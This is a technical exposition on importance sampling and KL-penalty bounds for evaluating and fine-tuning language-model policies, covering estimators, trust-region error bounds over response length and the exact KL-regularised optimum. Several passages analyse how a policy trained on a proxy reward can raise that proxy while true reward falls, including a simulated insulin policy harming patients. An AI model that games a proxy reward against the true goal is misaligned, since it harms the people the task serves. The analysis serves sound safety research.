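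E|Ĵ − J(π)| ≤ ‖r‖·(e^(−t/4) + 2√(P_π(log w > KL + t/2))).

The proof splits the outputs by whether their weight w is above or below c = e^(KL+t/2). For outputs below c, w² is at most c·w, so the noise from them is at most ‖r‖·√(c/n), which gives the e^(−t/4) term. The other term bounds the error from outputs above c, which depends on how likely the trained policy is to produce them.

For the converse, let the reward be 1 everywhere and n = e^(KL−t). The weight averages 1 under the reference, so by Markov's inequality each draw's weight exceeds e^(KL−t/2) with probability at most e^(−KL+t/2). The chance that any of the n draws has such a weight is therefore at most e^(−t/2). If none does, the estimate reflects only the trained policy's low-weight behaviour, and if the trained policy rarely behaves that way, the estimate falls far below the true value of 1. Too few samples therefore usually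 lead to an underestimate.

The cut-off is sharp when log w varies little, compared with KL, across the trained policy's outputs. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the reference is 100 fair coin tosses and the target is 100 tosses with a 70% chance of heads. KL is 8.2 nats, so e^KL is about 3,700, while 1 + χ² is 2.8 million. The standard deviation of log w is 3.9, which spreads the cut-off over a factor of about 50 in each direction. The theorem doesn't settle what happens within this range, but *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. Across a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate for a constant reward converges to the right value if and only if w(y)/n tends to zero in probability for an output y drawn from the trained policy.

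Sanz-Alonso's results show where the χ² requirement comes from. By the variance formula, estimating a constant reward with small mean squared error requires n to be large compared with χ². He also proves, without relying on mean squared error, that with fewer than roughly χ² samples there is at least an even chance that the method either overestimates a constant reward or gets the average of the weight wrong. With fewer than roughly e^KL samples, the same holds with the log weight in place of the weight. So χ² samples are needed when the reward may be as extreme as the weights, which a reward between 0 and 1 cannot be unless the weights are also bounded.

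The rare-response policy shows both differences. With a million logged responses and a constant reward of 1, the root-mean-square error is 0.32, nearly all of it from the one dataset in a thousand that contains the rare response. The average absolute error is 0.02, and the typical error is 0.01. The estimate is therefore good by the standard of Chatterjee and Diaconis but poor by mean squared error. If the rare response instead has a reward of −1,000, the estimate from a typical dataset misses a loss of 10. This is consistent with their theorem, because its error bound is proportional to ‖r‖, which is then about 100.

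The smaller sample size also comes with a slower guaranteed rate of improvement. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating rare events, derives this rate by substituting t = log n − KL into the theorem. The term e^(−t/4) becomes (e^KL/n)^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. Cutting the χ² bound on the same error, √(χ²/n), to a tenth takes only 100 times as much, but that bound gives no guarantee when χ² is infinite. Whenever χ² is finite, the actual error eventually shrinks at the faster rate, although the theorem guarantees only the slower one.

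### Gaussian examples

Suppose each output is a single number x, which the reference policy draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the trained policy draws x from a Gaussian with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the weight is e^(3x−4.5). KL is 4.5 nats, so e^KL is about 90, while χ² is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100.

Neither number of samples gives an accurate estimate. A sample of 90 contains on average one value above 2.3, where the trained policy puts 76% of its probability. A sample of 8,100 contains on average one value above 3.7, where the trained policy still puts 25%. For a constant reward of 1, the root-mean-square error at n = 8,100 is 1.0, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 810,000 samples. In the KL theorem, making e^(−t/4) equal to 0.1 takes 900,000 samples, and the probability term then adds another 0.5 to the error bound, because the standard deviation of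 log w is 3, which is not small compared with the KL divergence of 4.5. Both e^KL and χ² give only orders of magnitude, and a developer who relied on the theorem and collected 90 responses would learn very little.

If the mean instead stays at 0 and the variance doubles, KL is ½(1 − log 2), or 0.15 nats, but χ² is infinite. The squared weight grows as e^(x²/2), exactly as fast as the reference density shrinks, so the integral that defines χ² diverges. At 1.9 times the reference variance, 1 + χ² is only 2.3.

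The table also includes an example from Cortes and colleagues in which the standard deviation grows tenfold. Its last two columns show how much of the trained policy's probability lies in the region of highest weights where a sample has, on average, one draw. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same region to approximate how far a typical estimate falls short.

| Trained policy | KL | χ² | Out of reach, n = 1,000 | Out of reach, n = 1 million |
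|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 46% | 4% |
| Variance doubled | 0.15 | Infinite | 2% | 0.05% |
| Standard deviation ×10 | 47 | Infinite | 74% | 62% |

For bounded rewards, the policy with doubled variance is the easiest of the three to evaluate, even though its χ² is infinite. If we exclude weights too large to turn up in a million draws, the variance of the weights is about 1 and the typical error is about 0.001. But no guarantee based on χ² applies to this policy. KL correctly distinguishes it from the policy with ten times the standard deviation, for which importance sampling is hopeless.

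In an experiment by Cortes and colleagues with a two-dimensional classifier, importance weighting learned quickly when the training data had 0.75 times the spread of the target data, which is wide enough to keep χ² finite. At 0.3 times the spread, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points.

### Clipped weights

The most common fix is to replace w with min(w, c) for some threshold c. The variance is then at most c/n, because E_ref[min(w, c)²] ≤ c·E_ref[w] = c. But the estimate becomes too low on average, by at most P_π(w > c), the probability that the trained policy produces an output whose weight exceeds c.

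Clipping solves the rare-response case, since a threshold of c = 1 limits the variance to 1/n and the bias to 0.01. It helps much less when the trained policy often produces outputs with large weights. For the Gaussian shifted by 3, with a million samples, a threshold of 1,000 limits the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.03 but allows a bias of up to 0.21. Raising the threshold to 10,000 lowers the limit on the bias to 0.06 but raises the limit on the standard deviation to 0.10.

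*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the clipping threshold by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error, with a bias term proportional to the share of logged weights above the threshold. In a classification task studied by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation error.

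### Self-normalised weights

Another repair divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĵ_SN = Σ w(y_i)·r(y_i) / Σ w(y_i).

This is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always stays within their range, and it is exactly right when the reward is constant. But it is biased, because it is a ratio of two noisy sums. Metelli and colleagues bound the bias by √(χ²/n) for rewards between 0 and 1. González, Elvira and Míguez (2026) show in *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* that if no weight exceeds M, the error is at most a constant times M/√n. Guarantees for finite samples are otherwise scarce, and *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) suggests that this is because the shared denominator makes all the terms depend on one another.

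The e^KL requirement also applies to the self-normalised estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of their theorem for it, in which the worst-case reward is 1 on low-weight outputs and 0 on high-weight ones. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 3, let the reward be 1 for outputs up to 3 and 0 above. The trained policy's true performance is 0.5, but about 89% of samples of size 90 contain nothing above 3, and each of these gives a self-normalised estimate of exactly 1. The ordinary estimate tends to be too low when the sample misses the outputs the trained policy produces most often. The self-normalised estimate in effect treats the missing outputs as earning the same reward as those in the sample, so it is too high if training has moved the policy towards outputs with lower rewards.

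### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model r̂ of the reward and uses the logged data to correct it:

Ĵ_DR = E_π[r̂] + (1/n) Σ w(y_i)·(r(y_i) − r̂(y_i)).

For a language model, the first term is easy to estimate, because a developer can sample responses from the trained policy and score them with r̂. If the weights are exact and r̂ was fitted to separate data, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate r̂ is, because the correction cancels the error in r̂ on average. If r̂ is exact, the correction is zero, so errors in the weights do not matter. The estimator is called doubly robust because either condition is enough to make it unbiased.

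The variance of the correction is at most E_ref[w²(r − r̂)²]/n. If r̂ is never wrong by more than 0.1, the variance is at most 0.01(1 + χ²)/n, and 8,100 samples are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the shifted Gaussian example. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extended the doubly robust estimator and often got mean squared errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods.

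Even a crude r̂ can help. Setting it to 1 everywhere is equivalent to estimating the trained policy's shortfall from a perfect score and subtracting that from 1. Suppose the filtered policy succeeds 99% of the time. Because every weight is 100, estimating its rewards directly gives an average squared term of 99, while estimating its failures gives an average of 1. More generally, a lemma of Cortes and colleagues shows that the variance is smaller when the expected loss is small, though the bound then uses a Rényi divergence of higher order.

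The doubly robust estimator relies entirely on r̂ for outputs that the data do not cover. If r̂ is too high for a response that never appears in the log, the correction term cannot remove the error. Also clipping the weights at c reintroduces a bias of at most P_π(w > c) times the largest error of r̂ on outputs with w > c.

### Why a bad sample can look healthy

The usual check on an importance-sampling estimate, computing its variance from the same sample, can miss large errors because the sample lacks the weights that would make the variance large. In the coin-tossing example, Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted the estimated standard deviation for samples of up to a million with a constant reward of 1. It stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where the actual error was large. They also proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, whatever the two distributions are, by which the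 estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. Their bound on that size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows that the check is unsound in principle but not how often it fails.

Sanz-Alonso's figures seem to include an example of this. For a Gaussian shifted by 3.5, he estimated χ² from 100 million simulated draws and reported a necessary sample size of about 10,000. His formula gives about 173,000 with the exact χ². The shortfall is about as large as expected if the draws came from the reference, because the largest of 100 million such draws is typically near 5.6, while most of χ² comes from values around 7.

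Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this share is small, say below 1%. In the coin-tossing example, this test correctly flagged the samples that were too small. They prove that a small share is necessary for accuracy, but also give a case where it is not sufficient. The reference picks uniformly among N outputs, and the target gives one of them slightly more than half the total probability. Until n approaches N, nearly every sample misses that output and consists of equal weights of ½, so the largest share is only 1/n.

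This difficulty is worse for rare disasters. Let A be a set of disastrous responses and π_A the trained policy restricted to A. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the trained policy's probability of A to within a small fraction of its value takes about e^(KL(π_A‖π_ref)) samples from the reference, and Beh and colleagues prove that this number is at least 1/π_ref(A). If the reference causes the disaster once in a million responses, the log must contain well over a million responses, however close the two policies are.

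Since both policies' probabilities are usually available, a developer can check for large weights missing from the logged data by sampling the trained policy and computing the weights of its outputs. This requires no reward labels and directly tests the condition of Beh and colleagues. A batch of 1,000 outputs from the rare-response policy will almost certainly include several with a weight of ten million, which a million logged responses cannot cover. If none of the 1,000 has a weight above c, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of the trained policy's outputs do, and clipping at c adds at most 0.003 of bias when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the reward has no lower bound, the unseen 0.3% could include a loss of any size.

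## How the bounds grow with the length of a response or task

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an agent may write many responses during a single task. The importance weight of the whole output is the product of the weights of its tokens. Differences between the policy and the reference that are too small to notice at one token can therefore become large over a response, and how fast they grow depends on the divergence used to measure them.

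### From tokens to whole responses

Let s_t be the prompt and the text before token t, and let w_t = π(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t) be the weight of that token. Then log w is the sum of the log w_t, and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_π[KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))].

The rule is exact even when tokens depend on one another, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it for the opposite direction of KL, where the texts s_t come from the reference policy, in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The rule implies that if the KL at every token is at most ε nats, the KL of a T-token response is at most Tε nats, as *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states.

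For chi-squared divergence, 1 + χ² = E_ref[w²] = E_ref[w_1²·w_2²⋯w_T²]. Given the text so far, the average of w_t² is one plus the χ² of that single token. If this value is the same whatever the text so far, the factors come out of the average one at a time, starting with the last token, and

1 + χ² = (1 + χ²_token)^T.

If each token has a χ² of 0.01, its KL is about 0.005 nats, since KL is roughly half of χ² for small changes.

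| Tokens | KL | e^KL | 1 + χ² | Pinsker's cap on the fall, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 7.4 | 54 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 1,000 | 5 | 150 | 21,000 | Vacuous |
| 4,000 | 20 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | Vacuous |

The gap between 150 and 21,000 comes from the spread of the log weight. Under the trained policy, each token's log weight has a mean of 0.005 and a variance of about 0.01. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the mean grows to 5 and the variance to 10, and the total is close to Gaussian. A typical response has a weight near e⁵, or about 150. But the average of e^x for a Gaussian x is e raised to the mean plus half the variance, so the average weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Most of that average comes from responses with weights around e¹⁵, or three million, though fewer than one response in a thousand has a weight that large.

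By effective sample size, a million logged 1,000-token responses are thus equivalent to about 48 fresh ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold, e^KL, requires fewer logged responses, but the log weight's standard deviation of 3.2 makes it uncertain by a factor of about 24 in either direction. At 4,000 tokens, even e^KL is half a billion responses, so neither measure helps.

The product rule assumes that the divergence is spread evenly, and an uneven spread can make χ² far larger. For example, two policies might each produce a certain group of responses 1% of the time, with a KL of 500 nats within that group, and agree on all other responses. The average KL is still 5 nats, but 1 + χ² is at least 0.01·e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁵.

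A trained policy that writes longer responses accumulates more KL, even if each token is as close to the reference as before. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of per-token divergence by expressing performance as expected response length times a per-token average.

### The performance difference identity

All the bounds on the fall in performance assume the worst-case relationship between the reward and the change in policy. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proved an exact formula that instead takes into account whether each choice improved or worsened performance.

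Let V(s) be the average final reward if the reference policy completes the response from text s, and let Q(s, a) be the same average after the token a has been added to s. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a. Now let the trained policy write a response, and track V as the text grows. It starts at a value whose average over prompts is J(π_ref), and it ends at the reward of the finished response, whose average is J(π). Each token changes V by its advantage, so

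J(π) − J(π_ref) = Σ_t E_π[A(s_t, y_t)].

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for agents, where the environment replies after each turn. The replies can also raise or lower V, but on average they leave it unchanged because Q already averages over them.

The formula is awkward to use because it averages over texts that the trained policy writes, for which a developer may have no rewards. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a training method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, averages over the reference policy's texts instead:

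L = Σ_t E_ref[w_t·A(s_t, y_t)].

This surrogate needs only the weights of single tokens, which vary far less than the weights of whole responses. Its error comes from ignoring how the trained policy's earlier tokens change the text that later tokens follow.

In this literature, the reference is usually the policy that generated the latest batch of data, so it changes after every update. If each update provably raised true performance, the trained policy could move arbitrarily far from the initial policy without ever performing worse than it. But this would require computing the advantages from the true reward, because the guarantee covers only the proxy when they are computed from a proxy.

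*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to get a guarantee that does not weaken with length. In the simplest case, its ideal policy multiplies the probability of each action that is better than the median by 1 + ε, and the probability of every other action by 1 − ε. The average advantage is then at least zero in every state, so performance cannot fall whichever states the policy reaches. This holds even though, with ε = 0.2, the weight of a 1,000-token response could reach 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁹, so a huge divergence does not by itself imply a loss. However, the designer must know the value of every action in every state to construct the ideal policy. A neural network also only approximates that policy, which brings error terms back into the guarantee.

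### Trust-region bounds and response length

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the surrogate's error for a response of at most T tokens. Their starting point is the algebraic identity

w − 1 = Σ_t (w_t − 1)·w_{t+1}⋯w_T.

Multiplying both sides by the reward and averaging under the reference gives the performance gap. The surrogate replaces all the later weights, w_{t+1}⋯w_T, with 1. It therefore goes wrong only to the extent that the policies differ at some token and differ again at a later one. A response contains T(T − 1)/2 such pairs of tokens. If the total variation distance is at most ε at every token, whatever the text so far, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, each pair contributes at most 4ε², so

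J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ L − 2T(T − 1)ε².

If each token's KL is at most δ nats, Pinsker's inequality bounds the error for a response of T tokens by T(T − 1)δ. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this holds for either direction of KL, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the same total variation using either one.

The older bounds apply to endless tasks in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Their error term is 2γξε²/(1 − γ)², where ξ is the size of the largest advantage and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the number of steps, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Text generation normally uses no discount, so γ = 1 and the error term is infinite. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) keep the discounted constant in their theorem, but the objective they train on effectively sets γ to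 1, so the theorem gives no finite guarantee for that objective.

Li and colleagues tighten the finite-length bound by estimating the shift in the texts differently. The older argument sums total variation over tokens, so by token t the texts could have shifted by up to (t − 1)ε. They instead sum KL and apply Pinsker's inequality once to the total, which gives √((t − 1)δ/2). The square root reflects the fact that random differences partly cancel. The error then grows as T^(3/2) rather than T².

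Li and colleagues call a bound vacuous when the error exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The longest responses that pass this test are short:

| Bound, for rewards from 0 to 1 | Longest response at 0.0001 nats per token | Longest response at 0.005 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error T(T − 1)δ | 100 tokens | 14 tokens |
| Surrogate error (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | About 380 tokens | About 28 tokens |
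| Pinsker's cap on the fall, √(Tδ/2) | 20,000 tokens | 400 tokens |

At 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the T² bound on the error is 1,677 and the T^(3/2) bound is 35. Li and colleagues reduce the bound to 4.1 by also assuming that the two policies differ by a total variation of 0.05 over whole responses and at most 0.005 on single tokens. They describe their guarantee as non-vacuous, but a bound of 4.1 does not meet their own criterion. With the same figures, the bound would fall below 1 only for responses shorter than 1,000 tokens.

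The assumption of 0.05 is also much more informative on its own, because with rewards between 0 and 1 it limits any change in performance to 0.05. The surrogate bounds are meant to certify that an update improved performance. A developer who only wants to know how far performance could have fallen gets a better bound from the divergence of whole responses, as the last row of the table shows.

Developers train with much looser thresholds than those in either column. Qi and colleagues block updates that push a token further from the reference once its total variation exceeds 0.15. If 0.15 were a strict cap at every token, the error bound would stay below 1 for responses of up to five tokens. Their stability experiments allowed a context of 8,000 tokens, for which the bound would be about 2.9 million, so the theorem motivates the threshold but guarantees nothing at that length.

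Another proven version of the bound uses the average divergence instead of the maximum. It limits the error to four times the expected sum of the tokens' total variations. This limit has no T² term, but it stays below 1 only if the sum is below 0.25. For 1,000 tokens, that allows an average total variation of 0.00025 per token. A token with a KL of 0.005 nats typically has a total variation of about 0.04, which is 160 times that average.

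Another refinement accounts for where in the response the policies differ. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token's contribution to the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a 1,000-token response, a change at the first token adds 999 times as much to the bound as the same change at the second-to-last. They therefore cap the running average of the divergence from the start of the response, as well as the divergence at each token. If the cap on the average is a tenth of the cap on single tokens, the error bound shrinks tenfold, but it still grows as T².

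Except for the average version, these bounds require a cap on the divergence in every context the policies could reach, and a small average KL does not guarantee one. Li and colleagues prove this with a context that arises with probability p, where the two policies differ by 1 nat. That context adds only p nats to the response's KL, so the total can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

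For agents, a developer can treat each complete turn as one action. Ren and colleagues show that the error then grows with the square of the number of turns. For a task of 10 turns with up to 500 tokens each, again at 0.0001 nats per token, their error bound is 4.5 with whole-turn weights. Using single-token weights inside each turn adds about 250. Pinsker's inequality caps the fall in performance at 0.5, because the KL of the whole task is at most 0.5 nats.

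With only one turn, whole-turn weights give zero error, because only the prompt precedes the response and both policies share it. The surrogate is then ordinary importance sampling. The difficulty is the variance, because each weight covers a whole response. In the 1,000-token example, 1 + χ² is 21,000. Single-token weights avoid that variance but bring back the error.

### When actions change what comes next

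Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes to illustrate the effect of accumulated differences. In the simulator, a policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference, so at any one moment the two policies choose doses in nearly the same way. But the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range, because they depend on all the earlier doses as well as the latest one.

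In a simple model, doses vary independently with standard deviation σ, and the trained policy lowers the average dose by 0.1σ. The KL per dose is 0.005 nats, as in the token example, and the total variation distance is 0.04. After 1,000 doses, the expected total dose is lower by 100σ, while its standard deviation is only 32σ. The total variation distance between the two policies' total doses is then 0.89. A reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the total dose could therefore fall by as much as 0.89, so the looseness of Pinsker's inequality is only part of the reason its bound is vacuous at this length.

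One can compare policies in such tasks by their action distributions, which give the probability of each action in each state, and average the divergence over the states that the trained policy visits. One can also compare their occupancy measures, which also reflect how often each policy reaches each state. In the insulin example, the action distributions are close but the occupancy measures are far apart.

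Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee true performance. Their theorem covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL, χ² and total variation, and any scaling of the penalty that increases with the divergence and that the designer fixes before knowing the environment. For every such penalty and every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the proxy has that correlation with the true reward under the reference policy, but another policy scores better than the reference on the penalised proxy while earning less true reward.

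The proof constructs an environment with four states, A to D. The true reward is +1 in A and C and −1 in B and D. The proxy agrees in A and B but has the opposite sign in C and D. The task never leaves A, B or D once it is there, but one action in C leads to D. Take a correlation of 0.5 and a discount of γ = 0.999, which corresponds to about 1,000 steps:

- The reference policy leaves C with probability 0.001 at each step. It spends 12.5% of its discounted time in C and 12.5% in D.
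- The other policy leaves C with probability 0.002. Its share of time in C drops to 8.3%, and the difference goes to D.
- True reward falls by 0.083 and the proxy rises by 0.083.
- The KL between the action distributions, averaged over steps, is only 0.00003 nats.

A strong enough penalty would deter this policy, but for any fixed penalty strength, there is an environment of this kind where the penalty is too weak to deter such a policy. Moving γ closer to 1, and reducing the probabilities of leaving C to match, makes the average KL arbitrarily small and hardly changes the loss of true reward.

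In the example, summing the KL over the task instead of averaging it gives a valid and informative bound. The sum is 0.03 nats and stays near that value as γ approaches 1. Rewards span a range of 2, so Pinsker's inequality caps the fall at 0.25. The theorem does not cover a penalty on the sum, because converting an average into a sum requires multiplying by the length of the task, and the designer fixes the scaling before knowing that length.

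The theorem does not apply to a single-turn chatbot, because nothing follows its response and the two comparisons therefore coincide. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for KL they also coincide when each token is an action, because the state is then the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. This version of the result uses the sum of the tokens' KL values, not their average. But in Melo and colleagues' formulation, the objective of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training models to reason, averages the KL penalty over the response's tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a given β then penalises the total KL a thousand times less than it would with a sum.

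Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results once developers train language models over many turns or with tools, as Ren and colleagues now do. A developer who checks how closely each turn resembles the reference's turns and then averages the results is in the same position as the designer in the theorem. An agent that is slightly less careful at every step could end up in states that the reference almost never reaches, such as a codebase full of small unreviewed changes.

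Summing the KL over the whole task avoids this problem. It works even if the tools respond randomly, because both policies use the same tools and the probabilities of the tools' replies cancel in the importance weight. But the sum grows with the length of the task. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens at an average of 0.005 nats each is 250 nats from its reference, and Pinsker's inequality would give a nontrivial bound on its performance only if the average were below 0.00004 nats per token.

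## What a KL penalty guarantees about the policy it produces

The bounds so far hold for any policy at a given divergence from the reference. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty targets one particular policy, which has properties that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee.

### The exact optimum

With r̂ as the proxy reward, fine-tuning maximises

J_β(π) = E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

For each prompt, define a tilted version of the reference policy:

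π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r̂(y)/β)/Z, where Z = E_ref[e^(r̂/β)].

With f = r̂/β, the identity that proved the Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the objective into

J_β(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_β is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both give this proof. Many papers write η or β for what is 1/β here.

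If the proxy lies between 0 and R, then Z is between 1 and e^(R/β), so every importance weight, e^(r̂/β)/Z, is between e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the same limits for rewards between −B and B, where R = 2B. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

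The KL of the optimum also has a limit. Hoeffding's lemma states that log E[e^(X − E[X])] ≤ L²/8 for any variable X with range L. Apply it to X = −r̂/β under the tilted policy. Because the average of e^(−r̂/β) under that policy is 1/Z, the left side becomes E_(π_β)[r̂]/β − log Z, which is exactly KL(π_β‖π_ref). Therefore

KL(π_β‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²).

KL also cannot exceed the log of the largest weight, which is at most R/β. This limit is tighter than the earlier one when β is below R/8. For example, with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the earlier limit is 12.5 nats and this one is 10 nats.

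KL, χ² and total variation are each an average, under the reference, of a convex function of the weight, so they are largest when the proxy takes only the values 0 and R. Maximizing each over how often the proxy equals R under the reference gives a χ² of sinh²(R/(2β)) and a total variation of tanh(R/(4β)). The table uses R = 1 and a true reward that also lies between 0 and 1.

| β | Cap on weights | Limit on KL, in nats | Largest χ² | Largest fall in true performance |
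|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 | 5,500 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 20 | 120 million | 0.9999 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty guarantees almost nothing about average performance, but the cap on the weights limits rare harms. If the reference causes a disaster once in a million responses, the optimal policy causes one in at most 2.2% of responses. The optimal policy's KL is at most 6.7 nats at this β, but another policy with that KL could cause a disaster in more than half of its responses.

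The cap holds for each prompt separately, whereas a limit on average KL allows very large changes on a few prompts. It also holds for the whole response, whatever its length, because r̂ gives each response a single score. In the earlier example with a small, steady divergence at every token, 1 + χ² grew exponentially with length and reached 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. For the exact optimum at β = 0.1, 1 + χ² never exceeds about 5,500.

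### When the cap does not apply

A KL budget does not cap the weights, even if training finds the policy that maximises the proxy within the budget. Mroueh notes that this policy is also a tilted one, but the budget determines its β. For example, a proxy might give 1 to a single response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ and 0 to all others. The best policy within 0.15 nats raises that response's probability to 1%, which is a weight of ten million and corresponds to a β of 0.062. With β fixed at 0.1, the optimum raises it only to 0.002%.

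The cap also needs a proxy with a known range, so a developer whose reward model has unbounded output has to clip that output or pass it through a bounded function.

The guarantee also requires the penalty to apply to the total KL of the response. If training penalises the average over tokens instead, a nominal β of 0.1 gives a cap of e^10,000 for 1,000-token responses.

Liu (2026) points out in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that the cap on whole trajectories holds when actions have deterministic results, as in writing text token by token, but can fail for agents whose environment responds randomly. Suppose an agent has up to three attempts at a task worth 1 in total. At each attempt it can take a risky action, which succeeds half the time, or a safe one, which earns nothing. The reference takes the risky action once in 1,000 attempts. At β =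 0.1, the optimal policy is 115 times as likely as the reference to take the risky action at the first attempt, 122 times at the second and 129 times at the third. A run with three failed risky actions therefore earns nothing but has a weight of 1.8 million, about 80 times the cap.

This happens because the optimum weighs each action by its expected result. In a deterministic task, the expected and actual results are the same, and the tilts at successive steps add up to the total reward divided by β. When results are random, each unlucky result can make the policy tilt again. Liu proves a weaker limit for such tasks. If an event has probability p under the optimum, its probability under the reference is at least proportional to a power of p, but that power grows with the length of the task divided by β.

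Finally, training only approximates the optimum. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a lower bound for algorithms that learn about a model by sampling responses from it. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is at least on the order of the optimum's largest weight or e^(R/β), whichever is smaller. A small β therefore allows large gains, but finding the optimum can then take many samples.

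By the identity above, a policy whose penalised score is ε below the maximum has a KL divergence of ε/β from the optimum, but this does not limit its weights. Suppose the optimum leaves the rare response's probability at 10⁻⁹, and a second policy is identical except that it raises that probability to 1%. At β = 0.1, the second policy's score is 0.015 lower. A training run that gets within 0.015 of the maximum would normally count as a success, and it could have produced either policy.

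Dymetman shows that the set of policies a network can represent also matters. For a proxy that only marks answers right or wrong, the optimum approaches the reference filtered to right answers as β shrinks. If the reference is right 1% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 is already right 99.6% of the time. It keeps the reference's mix of right answers and makes no output more than about 100 times as likely as the reference does. But a network may be unable to represent this policy. In Dymetman's toy example, three of five outputs are right, and there are two candidate policies. The first is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference's mix. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and it scores higher on the penalised objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

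### What beating the reference shows

Developers rarely know the maximum of the penalised objective, but they can check whether the trained policy scores higher on it than the reference. The reference has no penalty, so its score is its average proxy reward. A policy that beats it therefore satisfies

E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] ≥ β·KL(π‖π_ref).

If β = 0.1, a policy 5 nats from the reference must have gained at least 0.5 in proxy reward. This bound does not involve the true reward, which may have fallen.

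A KL penalty limits the KL of any policy whose penalised score is at least the reference's, even if the policy is far from optimal. The policy's gain in proxy reward is at most R, the range of that reward, so its KL is at most R/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. By Pinsker's inequality, the gain is also at most R√(KL/2), so KL is at most R²/(2β²), four times the limit for the exact optimum. Neither limit caps the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's for a single response. At β = 0.1, a policy whose other changes raise its penalised score by 0.03 can also produce a response that is very rare under the reference 1% of the time and still beat the reference's score.

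### Best-of-n at the same KL

The cap of n on the weights of best-of-n sampling needs no limit on the range of the proxy, because the method uses only the ranking of the responses. The earlier limits on its KL and χ² are exact if no two responses have the same proxy reward and each has a negligible probability. Let u be the share of the reference's responses that score lower than a given one. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore the importance weight. Integrating gives

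KL = log n − (n − 1)/n and χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

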